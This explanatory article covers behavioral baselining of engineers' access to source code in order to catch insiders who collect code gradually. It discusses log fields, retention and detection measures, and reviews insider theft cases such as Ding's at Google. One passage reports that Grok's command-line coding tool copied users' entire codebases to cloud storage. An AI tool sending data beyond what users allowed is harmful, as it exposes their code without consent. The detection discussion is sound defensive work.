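# Behavioral baselining of engineers' source code access to catch gradual accumulation

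## What a behavioral baseline is and why source code is a hard case

Behavioral baselining is a way to detect people who misuse their access to a company's computer systems. Software records what each person normally does and flags activity that departs from it. Security teams use the method against insiders, people who misuse access their employer gave them, because insiders sign in with valid accounts and don't need to break in. (Definitions vary. *Insight into Insiders and IT* (Homoliak, Toffalini and colleagues, 2018) collects about a dozen, and several count anyone with legitimate access as an insider and reserve "insider threat" for the misuse.) Teams that apply the method to source code look for reading and copying that an engineer's job does not explain.

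Suppose an engineer on a software company's payments team can read nearly all of the company's code. Over a year, she opens every file of a pricing engine that another team maintains, a few on most working days, and keeps copies. This is gradual accumulation, which means collecting code over months in portions that each look like ordinary work. If she planned this in advance, she is also a patient insider, someone who spreads or prepares the collection over time.

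No single log entry would differ from ordinary work, because each records a valid account reading a file it is allowed to read. Any difference would be in the pattern of access. The pricing engine is some distance from her payments work, and perhaps none of her teammates opened it. She read nearly all of it, whereas someone chasing a bug reads the code around the bug, and she changed little or nothing there. If she had taken the payments code she works on every day, most of these differences would disappear.

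The number of files an engineer reads does little to reveal gradual copying. *Detecting Insider Information Theft Using Features from File Access Logs* (Gates, Li and colleagues, 2014) analyzes a year of logs from a large organization's commercial source code, with about two thousand users. In the last period of the data, roughly a month, the average user read about 600 different files, including about 300 that the user had not read before (the "new-file count" below). If the pricing engine has 1,200 files, copying it evenly over a year adds 100 a month to a count that already averages 300. Gates and colleagues also note that a user may access ten or a hundred times as many files in one period as in the next.

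### The vocabulary

A repository stores source code and the history of changes to it. A payments team might keep its programs and ten years of edits in one repository. A clone is a copy of a repository on another machine, normally with its full history, so an engineer who clones the payments repository onto a laptop also gets the ten years of edits.

Automated systems also read source code. One example is continuous integration (CI), which automatically builds and tests code after each change. *Why Google Stores Billions of Lines of Code in a Single Repository* (Potvin and Levenberg, 2016) reports that almost every change at Google triggered a rebuild of the code that depended on it. The repository served billions of file reads a day, most of them to build-and-test systems. Coding agents, which are AI systems that read, search and edit code on someone's behalf, add more reads. When an engineer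 asks an agent to fix a rounding error, the agent may open fifty files to find the right line.

User and entity behavior analytics (UEBA) software learns the normal activity of people and machines and flags departures from it. The baseline is the record of normal activity that the software compares new activity with, for instance that an engineer reads 600 files a month, mostly from the payments directory. The peer group is the set of colleagues whose access is compared with that engineer's, such as the other eight engineers on the payments team. Microsoft's *Advanced threat detection with User and Entity Behavior Analytics (UEBA)* explains that Microsoft Sentinel, one such product, scores each activity from 0 to 10 by how abnormal it is for the user and the user's peers.

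Recall is the share of real or simulated thefts that a detector flags. The false positive rate is the share of innocent people or events that it flags. In one test, Gates and colleagues flagged about 80% of simulated thefts at a false positive rate of 2.5%. At that rate, a detector monitoring 2,000 innocent engineers would flag 50 of them in each period. The simulated thefts in that test also involved between 1,000 and 2,500 files in a single period, which makes them much easier to notice than thefts of the same number of files spread over a year.

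It matters whether a rate counts people or events. Kantchelian, Neo and colleagues (2024) give an example with events in *Facade*, a paper on the system Google uses to detect insider threats. A company that logs 10 million events a day and flags 0.1% of them gets 10,000 alerts a day, which no ordinary security team can read. They accept lower recall in exchange for fewer alerts because, they argue, analysts who get too many start to ignore them.

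### Why permissions do not settle the matter

The *Common Sense Guide to Managing Insider Risk* (Gardner, Horneman and colleagues, 2021) recommends least privilege as a general rule, which here means giving each engineer access only to the code that the job requires. The reasoning is sound, since nobody can copy a file that they cannot open. The guide also acknowledges that smaller organizations may find the rule hard to apply, that fine-grained limits can get in the way of the business, and that companies tend to leave people's old access in place when they change jobs.

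Source code makes the rule even harder to apply, because nobody can say in advance which code a job will require. If a payment fails because the pricing engine rounds a number wrongly, the payments engineer has to read pricing code to find the cause. Gates and colleagues give debugging as one reason access to code has no stable pattern. They also point out that people who build the software need to read widely, while many developers need to read and change only a narrow part, and that the set of files keeps changing.

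Some companies have therefore left most of their code open. *Software Engineering at Google* (2017) describes how any Google engineer could generally view, check out and build any code, except for some valuable or security-critical code that the company restricted more tightly. *InnerSource Circumplex Model* (2025), a study of how developers in Japanese companies share code, includes a first-hand account of a firm where everyone in the shared GitHub organization could typically read every repository. While checking an accounting query, the writer could open the accounting system's code and any relevant code from the company's main services. These are only two companies, and the descriptions of Google are old, but they show that the engineer in the example is plausible.

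The usual compromise is to restrict access to a few critical pieces of code, leave the rest open and watch how people use it. Gates and colleagues note that this lets an insider make many permitted requests, with the risk building up across them. Better permissions would reduce the amount of code at stake, but baselining would still have to deal with whatever remains open.

### Own past, peers, or a fixed limit

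A detector can compare an engineer's current access with her own past access. This assumes that people mostly keep doing what they did before, which the data moderately support. In the logs that Gates and colleagues studied, users had already read about 52% of the files they opened in a given period. Eldardiry, Bart and colleagues warn in *Multi-Domain Information Fusion for Insider Threat Detection* (2013) that this comparison produces many false positives, because an innocent event, such as joining a new project, can change an employee's behavior overnight.

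A slow insider causes the opposite problem, since her collecting gradually becomes part of her own record. According to Gardner and colleagues, a temporary burst of work distorts a record that is too short, but a record that is too long is more likely to include malicious activity. In a version of its Sentinel reference from about 2024, Microsoft gives windows of 180 days for deciding whether a user has opened a resource for the first time, 10 days for deciding whether access to it is uncommon for that user, and 7 days for spotting a burst of similar operations. A year of steady collecting outlasts all three windows, so comparing the insider with her own past misses the theft once it has become habitual.

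Comparison with peers looks more promising here, because an insider can shape her own history but not her colleagues'. It also helps when an engineer changes projects. Eldardiry and colleagues don't treat a change in someone's activity as suspicious if other people in similar jobs have changed in the same way. Much depends on who counts as a peer. Gardner and colleagues suggest people with the same job title, department or office. Microsoft ranks up to twenty peers for each user by shared security groups and mailing lists, and gives small groups more weight because a five-person list is better evidence of what someone works on than a company-wide one.

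Peer comparison misses the theft of code that the engineer's peers also read. If the engineer had taken the payments code, her logs would have looked much like her colleagues'. Kantchelian and colleagues build this limit into their assumptions by defining the misuse they set out to catch as behavior that is atypical for someone with the same role and access. Peer comparison also works poorly when the group is badly chosen. If the "payments team" includes a build engineer and a designer, almost any amount of reading falls within the group's range.

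The oldest approach sets one limit for everyone, regardless of their own history or what their colleagues do, such as an alert whenever someone reads more than 2,000 files in a day. Such a limit is easy to explain, and an insider cannot raise it by gradually reading more, because it does not adapt to behavior. It works well against sudden bulk copying. *OrgForge-IT* (2026), a synthetic benchmark for testing whether language models can detect insiders, includes an abnormally high number of repository clones among its eight planted behaviors, and a simple count would find that. A fixed limit misses files taken in small portions. Lowering it does not help much, because a monthly limit that the payments engineer would cross with her 100 extra files would also catch a large share of her innocent colleagues.

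Commercial products combine several comparisons. Microsoft, for example, compares each user with their own history, their peer group and the whole organization. Combining the comparisons covers some of the gaps in each, but all three miss an engineer who slowly steals their own team's code.

### Reading code, holding a copy, taking it out

An engineer reads code when she opens a file, perhaps in a browser or a code search tool. She holds a copy when the files are on a machine she controls, as they are after a clone. She takes code out when she moves it outside the company, by upload, on a drive or by other means. Only the last is the loss the employer fears, and the repository does not record it.

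The repository can record each read that passes through its server and the moment when someone makes a copy. It cannot record what an engineer later reads or copies from a clone on her own machine. A repository baseline therefore covers reading through the server, but for the copies an engineer holds, it covers only when she obtained them.

How much an access log leaves out depends on the tools engineers use. In 2016, more than 80% of the people who used Google's repository worked through a cloud workspace that showed them the entire codebase as ordinary directories. Potvin and Levenberg write that the workspace stored only the files a developer had changed, fewer than ten on average, and that nobody had to clone the repository first. Google also logged read access to files in the repository. Where engineers clone whole repositories instead, a single log entry may cover ten thousand files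 without showing which ones the engineer opened.

Coding agents make it even harder to distinguish working with code from sending it outside the company. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Grok’s CLI caught uploading all your local files to the cloud* explains that agents send part of the code they read to the server that runs the model. If an outside company runs that server, some code leaves with every request, usually with the employer's approval. The same article reports that Grok's command-line tool copied users' entire codebases to cloud storage. None of this traffic passes through the repository, so the repository's log would show at most an ordinary clone some time earlier.

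An alert from a repository baseline is evidence of unusual reading or copying. Determining whether anything left the company requires other records, such as those of laptops, email and uploads. Sometimes no record exists. Gardner and colleagues mention that someone can film source code on a phone as it scrolls past, which network monitoring cannot detect. The repository's advantage over these other sources is that reading usually comes before removal, so if someone collects code for a year, the company has a year to detect it.

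### The claim that peers reveal a slow leak

People have hoped for more than a decade that baselining would catch this kind of insider. In *Code Theft*, an article for the security news site Dark Reading, Chiang (2015) described a worker who takes a small amount of code every week. Chiang wrote that an alert set at an arbitrary fixed value might miss this worker, but that comparing the worker's access patterns with those of peers who do not steal could reveal the leak.

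Chiang offered no measurements, neither a count of slow thefts caught nor a false positive rate. The article also came from a commercial setting. Four months before it appeared, the source code management company Perforce and the analytics firm Interset announced a product that gave risk scores to people's interactions with code (Jacob, 2015, *Perforce and Interset Deliver Industry’s First Intellectual Property Threat Detection*). Chiang's biography lists product marketing for UEBA tools and names Perforce as an employer. GitLab's *User behavioral analytics for source code repos*, an undated proposal for a similar feature, contains no measurements either. The claim may still be true, but it needs better evidence than the people selling the method have supplied.

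A fixed limit does miss a theft whose every portion stays below it, almost by definition, but it is much less certain that comparing engineers with their peers would catch one. If the comparison only counts files, an extra 100 a month won't stand out among colleagues whose own counts vary by more than that. If it also considers which files, access to the pricing engine should look unusual for someone in payments, but so does every legitimate visit to another team's code to find a bug. An engineer who is stealing code differs from one who is debugging mainly in how long she keeps coming back and how much of the subsystem she eventually covers. Testing Chiang's claim would require spreading simulated thefts over many months of real logs and counting how many the peer comparison flags, at a false positive rate low enough for investigators to look into every alert.

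## How insiders have taken code and technical files, and how quickly

Chiang imagined a worker who takes a little code every week. Most of what the public knows about real insiders comes from criminal cases, in which prosecutors have to show what someone took and when. These cases are few, and some of their details are only allegations, but they suggest what a detector has to catch. The insiders took anywhere from eight programs in about three years to three million files in four months. In most cases, they already worked with the material they took.

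### Linwei Ding at Google

Linwei Ding joined Google as a software engineer in 2019 and worked on the software that runs its supercomputing data centers, which train large AI models. According to the US Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025), he uploaded confidential files to a personal cloud account from May 21, 2022 to May 2, 2023. The government eventually counted 1,255 documents with about 14,000 pages, according to Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case*. More than 2,000 of the pages contained trade secrets, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty Of Economic Espionage*. However, Ding's lawyers wrote in a motion, quoted in MLex's *Former Google AI engineer Ding seeks new trial* (2026), that the jury had found 97 of 112 alleged trade secrets unproved.

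Investigators needed time to learn how much he had taken. The US Department of Justice's *Chinese National Residing In California Arrested* (March 2024) gives a figure of more than 500 files, and eleven months later prosecutors had found over 1,000.

Ding uploaded the 1,255 documents in batches. Spread evenly, they would have come to about 110 a month, close to the imaginary payments engineer's 100 files a month. He uploaded 129 files on the first day and more in each of the next two months, nearly 600 in all, according to The Wire China's account of the trial. He uploaded a second batch of alleged trade secrets in 2023, around the time he founded a company in China, Bloomberg Government reported in *Google Engineer Disputes AI Secrets in China Espionage Trial* (2026). Prosecutors argued that he uploaded more documents when potential investors asked for technical details, according to Bloomberg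 Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026).

Ding probably collected the material more steadily than he uploaded it. He had kept notes on his work since his first day at Google, and over time he made a habit of saving text and screenshots from the company's intranet in a notes application. Prosecutors described 18 months of such copying, ending in April 2023. His lawyers said the notes were personal and meant to help him remember his work. The jury convicted him, but intent is hard to detect from access logs, because an engineer who reads design documents to learn can leave the same entries as one who reads them to build a rival company.

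Much of this reading fitted his job. Prosecutors stated that Google had authorized Ding to see confidential information about the data centers' hardware, software and AI models, and that it restricted the trade secrets to employees whose duties related to them. The defense argued that more than 160,000 employees and contractors could open many of the documents, according to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026). On either account, he had permission to read them. Some of the documents may still not have been directly related to his daily work. For example, they covered the inner workings of Google's own AI chips, while the indictment describes his duties mainly as software for GPUs, which Google buys from another company. The Wire China, however, reports that he worked on both. The public record does not show how many of his teammates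 read the same documents.

Ding mainly took technical documents, such as chip specifications and software designs. He copied them from the intranet, so a baseline that covered only source code repositories would have missed his access to them.

### How Google found out

Google first noticed an upload in December 2023, seven months after the main uploads had ended. Ding, who was in China at the time, had uploaded 66 more files to another personal account. According to The Wire China, some contained information about Google employees, and the security team worried he might be planning to leave and recruit colleagues. An investigator questioned him by video on December 8. Ding denied having another job and signed a statement that he had deleted his copies. The investigator closed the case without learning of the earlier uploads.

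Three weeks later, someone outside Google told the company that Ding had presented his own start-up to investors in Beijing. Google suspended his access, searched the history of his network activity and found the uploads, 19 months after the first one. The logs had contained the evidence all along, and Google found it quickly once it had a reason to look.

At the trial, Google's security staff explained why they had missed Ding's copying. Software that tracks uploads and downloads on company devices records six million events a day, and a broader logging system records about three trillion data points. Ding's copying method also removed details, such as a document's author and original folder, that the upload monitor used to recognize sensitive material. The first batch was almost twice as large as the one upload Google noticed, so size does not explain why it missed the others.

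Google also had a simpler check, an automatic alert for employees whose badge and computer appeared to be in different places. Ding's intern was scanning Ding's badge at the office while Ding was in China, but The Wire China reports that Google did not flag the mismatch.

These were failures of upload monitoring and of a fixed rule. Google also has a behavioral detector, Facade, but the public record does not show how it scored Ding's activity or whether it covered the documents he read. The case therefore can't settle whether baselining catches slow insiders, but it does show how much time a detector may have. A detector that took six months to flag Ding would still have flagged him more than a year before the tip, although he had already uploaded nearly 600 documents by the six-month point.

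### The verdict and what followed

On January 29, 2026, a San Francisco jury convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven counts of theft of trade secrets. In August Judge Vince Chhabria acquitted him on the espionage counts but upheld the theft convictions, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). Chhabria found too little evidence that Ding had intended or known that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government. On September 1 the judge sentenced him to one day less than a year in prison and two years of supervised release, according to Miller's *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (2026). Ding was appealing his conviction in October, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

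In the acquittal ruling, Judge Chhabria called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. If that is right, Ding was not an especially patient insider, even though he collected files over a long period. He still went unnoticed for a long time at a company with Google's resources, which is uncomfortable for defenders.

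### Three cases involving software

Peter Williams took software much more slowly. He was an executive at Trenchant, the defense contractor L3Harris's cyber division, which made exploits, programs that use a software flaw to break into a device. A Russian broker paid him $1.3 million for eight of them between 2022 and July 2025, according to Local 10's *Senior executive for Florida-based defense contractor sentenced in espionage case* (2026). That is two or three a year, so a count of files would not have singled them out. Yet Williams admitted that the thefts had cost his employer an estimated $35 million. A judge sentenced him to 87 months in prison, according to Help Net Security's *Ex-L3Harris executive sentenced to 87 months for selling stolen cyber-exploit trade secrets* (2026).

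Prosecutors told the court that an internal investigation by his employer had falsely blamed one of Williams's subordinates while Williams looked on. When FBI agents confronted him in August 2025, they had receipts for cryptocurrency payments and his contract with the broker, all of which came from the sale. Investigators accused Williams of using an external hard drive to steal the exploits, so the company's records of its own computers might have shown the copying. A repository log would at best have shown that an executive had opened a few of his own division's products.

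Xu Jiaqiang, a developer at IBM from November 2010 to May 2014, took code that he had worked on. It was the source code of a file system, and he was one of a small group of employees with approved access to it. After resigning, he offered the code to two undercover officers and installed what appeared to be a working copy of the software on a computer network that the FBI had set up for the purpose. The US Department of Justice's *Chinese National Sentenced In White Plains Federal Court For Economic Espionage* reports his five-year sentence but gives no dates for the copying, so he may have taken the code in an afternoon or over three years. His reading might have looked normal in either case, because his job gave him a reason to read the code.

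Zhengquan Zhang allegedly stole code over several months, but hardly gradually. Zhang supervised engineers at the securities firm KCG Holdings and managed the source code of its trading platform, according to IBTimes UK's *Wall Street software engineer hacked colleagues*. Prosecutors accused him of stealing code between December 2016 and March 2017, when he allegedly gathered more than three million files and sent them to an outside website, according to the US Department of Justice's *Computer Engineer Arrested For Theft Of Proprietary Trading Code From His Employer*. That would average about 25,000 files a day, far more than an engineer could read, so even a crude limit on volume might have caught the theft if it covered the right system. IBTimes UK reports that Zhang was caught only after he hacked into colleagues' email accounts.

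Zhang also allegedly exceeded his permissions, including by installing a program to search for the encryption keys that protected parts of the code and by entering colleagues' computers remotely. Ding and Xu had permission to access the material they took, which came from systems they worked on. Comparing their access with that of their peers may therefore have revealed little unusual activity in either case.

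### Theft before a departure

Some insiders act much faster, often when they expect to lose their jobs or have decided to leave. Dmitry Sazonov had been a software engineer at the trading firm Susquehanna for 13 years when prosecutors charged him in 2017. According to the criminal complaint, as Markets Media describes it, he began trying to steal the source code of a trading platform in February, after learning that his supervisor had resigned. Prosecutors said he was afraid of being fired. The code was again part of his own work, but in this case the resignation appears to have prompted the attempt. FBI agents arrested him that spring, within a few months of when he began.

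Peter Kisang Kim, an engineer at the chip company Broadcom, took trade secrets before he left and referred to them while working for a start-up based in China. He pleaded guilty and received eight months in prison, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former Broadcom Engineer Sentenced To Eight Months In Prison*.

Hanley and Montelibano of Carnegie Mellon University's CERT program, which collects cases of insider crime, reported in 2011 that many insiders who stole intellectual property took at least some of it within 30 days of leaving. Someone who is leaving will soon lose access and may have a new employer or business that could use the material, which probably helps explain the timing. A resignation also gives the defender a date from which to search backward.

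Ding fits the 30-day pattern because it requires only that an insider took at least some of the material in that window. In December 2023 he uploaded 66 files and, less than two weeks before resigning, downloaded the stolen trade secrets to his own computer. But he had finished his main uploads almost eight months before he resigned. A review of only his last 30 days would have found the 66 files and missed more than 1,200 documents. Google would have had to go back 19 months to find the first upload.

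The finding supports checking people who leave, but it doesn't show that most theft is fast. To show that, researchers would need to know when each insider began stealing, which is often harder to establish than when the insider stopped.

### The slow thieves who are missing

These cases include only insiders who were noticed. An engineer who copied code for two years, told nobody and left on good terms would not appear in court files or studies of known cases. This selection bias can badly distort the apparent mix of fast and slow theft.

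Suppose that insiders commit 100 fast thefts and 100 slow ones, and that employers discover 60 of the fast ones and 10 of the slow ones. (The numbers are invented.) The record then contains 70 thefts, and 86% of them are fast, even though fast thefts make up only half of the total. More generally, let *s* be the true share of thefts that are slow, and let *p* and *q* be the chances of discovering a slow theft and a fast one. The share of slow thefts in the record is then

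*sp* / (*sp* + (1 − *s*)*q*).

To estimate *s* from the record, we need some idea of how *p* compares with *q*, and we can't learn that from known cases alone. If few known cases are slow, slow theft may be rare, or employers may seldom notice it.

Employers' search methods can make the distortion worse. If a company examines only the last 30 days before employees who resign leave, it will find only thefts from those 30 days, and its records will seem to confirm that it chose the right window. Discovery also cuts thefts short, so an insider caught in her second month counts as a two-month case even if she intended to continue for two years.

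The longer-running thefts that came to light are probably unusual as well. Ding promoted his start-up on a stage in Beijing, and Williams dealt with a broker who paid him repeatedly. Xu, who took code at an unknown pace, offered it to strangers. Nicholas Eftimiades, a former US defense official who tracks Chinese economic espionage, told The Wire China that other cases show behavior like Ding's, "but not quite as blatantly". What these men did with the material exposed them, and an insider who used it quietly or simply kept it would have given investigators far less to find.

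The cases here may also omit some of baselining's successes, because an employer whose baseline flags an engineer after three weeks of unusual file access may dismiss him without calling the police. The lack of a case among them in which a baseline exposed someone stealing files gradually is therefore only weak evidence against the method.

The known cases can still make tests with simulated thefts more realistic. A simulation in which the insider only takes a few files at a time, at a steady pace, would miss patterns like Ding's batches and Williams's eight programs. The table compares four episodes by pace; Ding appears twice because he worked at two speeds.

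| Tempo | Episode | Time and amount | What exposed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burst | Ding, December 2023 | 66 files in one upload | Google's security team noticed the upload; some files contained employee information |
| Burst | Zhang (alleged) | More than 3 million files in about four months | He broke into colleagues' email accounts |
| Gradual | Ding, 2022–2023 | 1,255 documents in just under a year, in batches | An outside tip about his presentation in Beijing, followed by a search of old logs |
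| Gradual | Williams, 2022–2025 | Eight exploits in about three years | The FBI obtained evidence of his payments and his contract with the buyer |

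## Which repository events to record and what they can show

Google could reconstruct Ding's uploads because it still had old records of his network activity. If the records had gone back only 180 days, Google would have found the 66 files from December 2023 and none of the 1,255 earlier documents.

Companies that monitor source code also have to decide how long to keep their records. A company that keeps them for years may still learn little, because a single entry can cover an entire repository.

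### What a clone hides

Git is the version control system behind GitHub and GitLab, two of the main services that host repositories. When an engineer clones a Git repository, the server sends her machine the latest commits, which are snapshots of the project, and all the history they lead back to, including every past version of every file, as GitHub's *Get up to speed with partial clone and shallow clone* (2020) explains. She can then open files, search them and compare them with older versions offline, and the server records none of this activity.

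An engineer keeps her copy current by running a fetch, which downloads whatever has changed since the last one. Engineers do this often, and some editors fetch automatically. If the payments engineer cloned the pricing engine, the server would log one clone and then a series of fetches. The entries would be the same whether she opened three of the 1,200 files or all of them.

A clone log therefore cannot show files accumulating, because the engineer goes from having no files to having 1,200 in one event. But if a company divides its code among several hundred repositories and she clones another one each month, a detector can use the log to track the growing number of repositories she holds. If the company keeps all its code in one repository, she has no others to clone after her first day. This gives a company that uses Git a reason to put its most valuable code in its own repository, where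 a clone is at least some evidence of what the engineer wanted.

Git can also make partial clones, which leave some of the data on the server until the engineer needs it. They exist because a full clone of an extremely large repository can take days and fill more than 100 GiB of disk space, according to Git's documentation. Partial clones mostly don't let the server record individual reads, because the most widely used kind still downloads every current file when the engineer first checks out the project. Those files are mainly what someone who wants a working copy needs, and only old versions stay on the server until requested.

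A partial clone reveals more if the engineer checks out only one part of the directory tree. Even then, her machine requests missing files by hash, a fingerprint of their contents, so the server would have to translate the hashes into file names before the log was much use. In many cases, Git also sends a separate request for each missing item, so the number of fetches can rise steeply even when little code is transferred.

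### Systems that send single files

A web-based code viewer usually sends one file at a time, and its server can log each one. A virtual file system works similarly. It shows the engineer the whole directory tree but retrieves a file's contents only when something opens the file. Google's cloud workspace gave engineers this kind of view.

Perforce's server can also record which files each user accesses. Each line of the log gives the date and time, the user and workspace, the IP address, the command, and the file with its revision number, according to Perforce's *P4AUDIT*. The log is off by default, and a company with several replica or edge servers has to configure it on each one to capture what engineers download there.

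Perforce logs transfers, however, and engineers normally transfer a directory to their machines before they open anything in it. Transferring the pricing engine could write 1,200 log lines within minutes. Reading the files afterward would leave as little trace on the server as reading them in a Git clone. The Perforce log is still more useful than a clone log, because it names the files an engineer transferred and shows whether she took only one directory.

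A per-file log can show accumulating access to files and directories, most clearly where the server sends each file when someone opens it. Gates and colleagues say their techniques apply to any large file repository or web-based information system. That seems fair, but a host that logs only clones and fetches does not supply the file counts the techniques need.

### The fields a baseline needs

A useful record identifies the person, credential, repository or path, action, time, device, client program and number of bytes sent. The credential can show whether an engineer used her own key or a token she gave to a script, and the byte count can distinguish a fetch of three changed lines from a download of ten years of history.

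The table compares the Git events in GitHub's *Audit log events for your organization* and GitLab's *Audit event schema and examples* with the Perforce log.

| Field | GitHub | GitLab | Perforce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | Account | Account | User name |
| Credential | Hashed token or key, and its type | SSH key or certificate, if she used one | No |
| Repository or path | Repository | Repository | File and revision |
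| Action | Clone, fetch or push | Git command | Perforce command |
| Time | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Device | IP address, optional | IP address | Workspace and IP address |
| Client program | Yes | No | No |
| Bytes | No | Sent and received | No |

Neither GitHub's nor GitLab's Git events include a file path. GitHub's events distinguish clones from fetches but omit the transfer size. GitLab's include the size but record the underlying Git command, which is the same for a clone and a fetch, so an analyst has to infer a clone from a large transfer. GitHub's three Git events don't cover reading a file in a browser, because that isn't a Git operation.

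GitHub offers a more detailed record for programs that read code through its API. GitHub's *Audit log events for your enterprise* lists an event that includes the URL of each request. When a program requests a file, the URL normally contains the file's path. A company has to enable this event and can receive it only by streaming, where GitHub sends events to the company's own storage as they occur.

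None of the three logs reliably identifies a physical device. An IP address may belong to an office or a home router, so the company has to match it with its network and laptop records. The company also needs to know each engineer's team and current projects. Splunk's *Monitoring use of Git repositories*, guidance from a company that sells log analysis software, lists roles, teams and project assignments among the information that helps identify unusual access. Without this information, a detector can show that an engineer opened pricing code, but not that another team is responsible for pricing.

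### When the records last a week

GitHub's cloud service for large companies keeps most audit events for 180 days but Git events for only seven, according to GitHub's *What are audit logs?*. A company that wants a longer history has to stream the events or collect them regularly. Companies that run GitHub on their own servers can choose how long to keep the data, but Git events aren't recorded until an administrator enables them. *Configuring the audit log for your enterprise* says the administrator must first set a finite retention period.

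GitLab streams Git events but does not store them. GitLab's *[Streaming Audit Event] Git fetch actions* explains that the events are so frequent that storing them would create too much data. GitLab's *Audit event types* specifies that streaming requires the Ultimate tier. A company that has not set up a destination for the stream has no history of clones. Perforce writes its log to the company's own disk, where it grows quickly, and the company decides how much to keep.

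A week of records is too little for a baseline that should cover months. At the payments engineer's steady pace, a per-file log kept for seven days would never contain more than about 23 of the 1,200 pricing files, or 2% of the subsystem. A log kept for 180 days would contain about half. Only a full year of records would show that she had read everything.

Short retention also distorts the comparison with her own past. If the detector keeps only a week of history, it counts a file she last opened eight days ago as new. This raises everyone's new-file count and makes her 100 extra files a month harder to notice.

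To avoid this, the company can keep one row for each engineer and file, with the dates of the first and latest reads, and delete the raw log. If 2,000 engineers each read 300 new files a month, the average in the data from Gates and colleagues, the table would grow by about 7 million rows a year, which an ordinary database can hold. The table omits the order and frequency of the reads in between, so investigators would still want the raw events for recent months. The company also has to start the table early, because it can't recover records of clones that the host has already deleted.

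### What to compute

The simplest measure for a clone log is the number of distinct repositories an engineer holds. A repository is counted when the engineer clones it, or when they fetch from it without a recorded clone, which usually means they already had a copy when logging began. The count is an estimate because the server doesn't record when someone deletes a copy, and it may miss old copies that nobody refreshes. It is still more informative than the counts of accesses and downloads that Splunk suggests, which go up when an engineer fetches the same repository more often.

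With per-file records, the company can compute the new-file count. If *F*(*t*) is the set of files that a person reads in month *t*, the count for that month is

*N*(*t*) = |*F*(*t*) \ (*F*(1) ∪ … ∪ *F*(*t* − 1))|,

the number of files in this month's set that appear in no earlier month. Two practical details can spoil it. Perforce logs each revision separately, so the software should ignore revision numbers, or every edit by a colleague will create a "new" file. And if a team moves a directory, all its files get new paths, which can make the whole team look like collectors for a month.

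The new-file count treats 100 files from one subsystem the same as 100 files scattered over the company. Coverage, the share of a subsystem that a person has ever read, does not. For a subsystem with the set of files *S*,

*C*(*t*) = |(*F*(1) ∪ … ∪ *F*(*t*)) ∩ *S*| / |*S*|.

Coverage suits gradual accumulation because it counts total access regardless of pace. In a subsystem of 1,200 files, an engineer who accesses 100 new files a month for a year reaches 100%, as does one who accesses all 1,200 in a day. Its weakness is that the result depends on how *S* is chosen. Anyone can reach 100% of a four-file directory, while a subsystem defined too broadly may hide the complete theft of its most valuable part. The company should therefore calculate coverage at several levels of the directory tree and mark by hand the subsystems that a competitor would want. *S* also changes as colleagues add and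 delete files, so the company should measure against the files that exist now and keep the older totals for comparison.

High coverage is normal for people who maintain a subsystem, so reads should be compared with contributions, including code reviews. An engineer who has read 1,200 pricing files and changed 200 of them probably works on pricing. If the engineer has changed none, the reads need another explanation, but there are many innocent ones. Security reviewers, architects and people planning a migration all read far more than they write. Git history shows which files each commit changed, often going back years, so changes can be counted even if the host kept the record of reads for only a week. In a clone log, the rough equivalent of reading without contributing is repeatedly fetching a repository but never pushing changes to it.

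The last measure is the age of the copy, which is the time since the engineer last fetched it. If she cloned the pricing engine in January to trace a bug and never fetched again, her copy is eleven months old by December, whereas weekly fetches would have kept it current. Regular fetches are weak evidence of intent because her editor may run them automatically, but an investigator can use the copy's age to judge how much the company stands to lose.

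### One year of collecting in three records

Suppose the payments engineer reads about five new pricing files each working day and saves a copy of each in a private folder. The pricing engine has its own repository. The table shows what each record would contain if the company kept it for the full year. The contents shown for the clone log apply if she made a full Git clone at the start, and those for the per-file log apply if the server sends each file when she opens it.

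| Record | After 1 month | After 6 months | After 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clone log | One clone; she holds all 1,200 files | Only fetches since | Only fetches since |
| Per-file log | 100 files, 8% coverage | 600 files, 50% coverage | 1,200 files, 100% coverage |
| Laptop log | 100 files copied to the folder, among many other file events | 600 files copied | 1,200 files copied |

When someone from payments slowly steals code from a pricing repository, the only useful evidence in the clone log is her clone of that repository on the first day. This is a year before she finishes the theft, but colleagues tracing a rounding error make the same clone. Waiting will not produce stronger evidence in the log, because it records only that one quick, ordinary download.

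The evidence in the per-file log grows over time. A colleague looking for a bug might stop after reading 60 pricing files, 5% of the total, whereas this engineer passes 25% in the third month and keeps reading without changing anything. Her new-file count would still look unremarkable. Coverage combined with contributions distinguishes her from most of her colleagues, but only after several months.

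Of the three places, only the laptop can record her saving the files to the folder. MITRE's *Detection Strategy for Exfiltration to Code Repository* (2025), from the nonprofit that maintains a widely used catalog of attack techniques, recommends recording file access, the programs that run and their network connections. Building the pricing engine on the laptop opens most of its 1,200 files in minutes, so if the company recorded only file access, coverage would jump to nearly 100% on the first day. The company has to know which program opened each file so that it can separate her editor from compilers and search indexers. MITRE's rules mainly target large file reads followed by uploads to outside code hosts, a pattern closer to Zhang's alleged bulk copying than to five files a day.

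## Separating people's reads from builds, tests and coding agents

Compilers and search indexers can open far more files on a laptop than its owner does, and the imbalance can be much greater on a company's servers. *Why Google Stores Billions of Lines of Code in a Single Repository* reports that Google's repository received about 500,000 queries a second on an average workday around 2015. That is roughly 43 billion a day, or 1.7 million for each of the 25,000 developers who used it. By comparison, an engineer who reads 600 files a month opens about 30 on a working day. The comparison is rough because a query is not always a file read, but people's own reading must have been a tiny share of the traffic. Software also made 24,000 of the 40,000 changes to the repository on a typical workday.

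These figures are old and Google was an extreme case, but a small company has the same problem. Suppose the payments team's repository has 10,000 files and the team makes 40 changes a day. Each change starts a CI job that copies all 10,000 files to a test machine. A per-file log would record 400,000 reads a day by CI and about 270 by the team's nine engineers. A clone log could record 40 clones a day by CI, while each engineer might clone the repository once and then only fetch.

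A detector has to separate people's reads from those made by builds, tests and coding agents before it can compare engineers. The easy way is to ignore every machine identity, meaning any account or token that software uses rather than a person directly. That removes most of the noise, but it also removes some of the reading that people do through software.

### What builds, indexers and agents leave in the log

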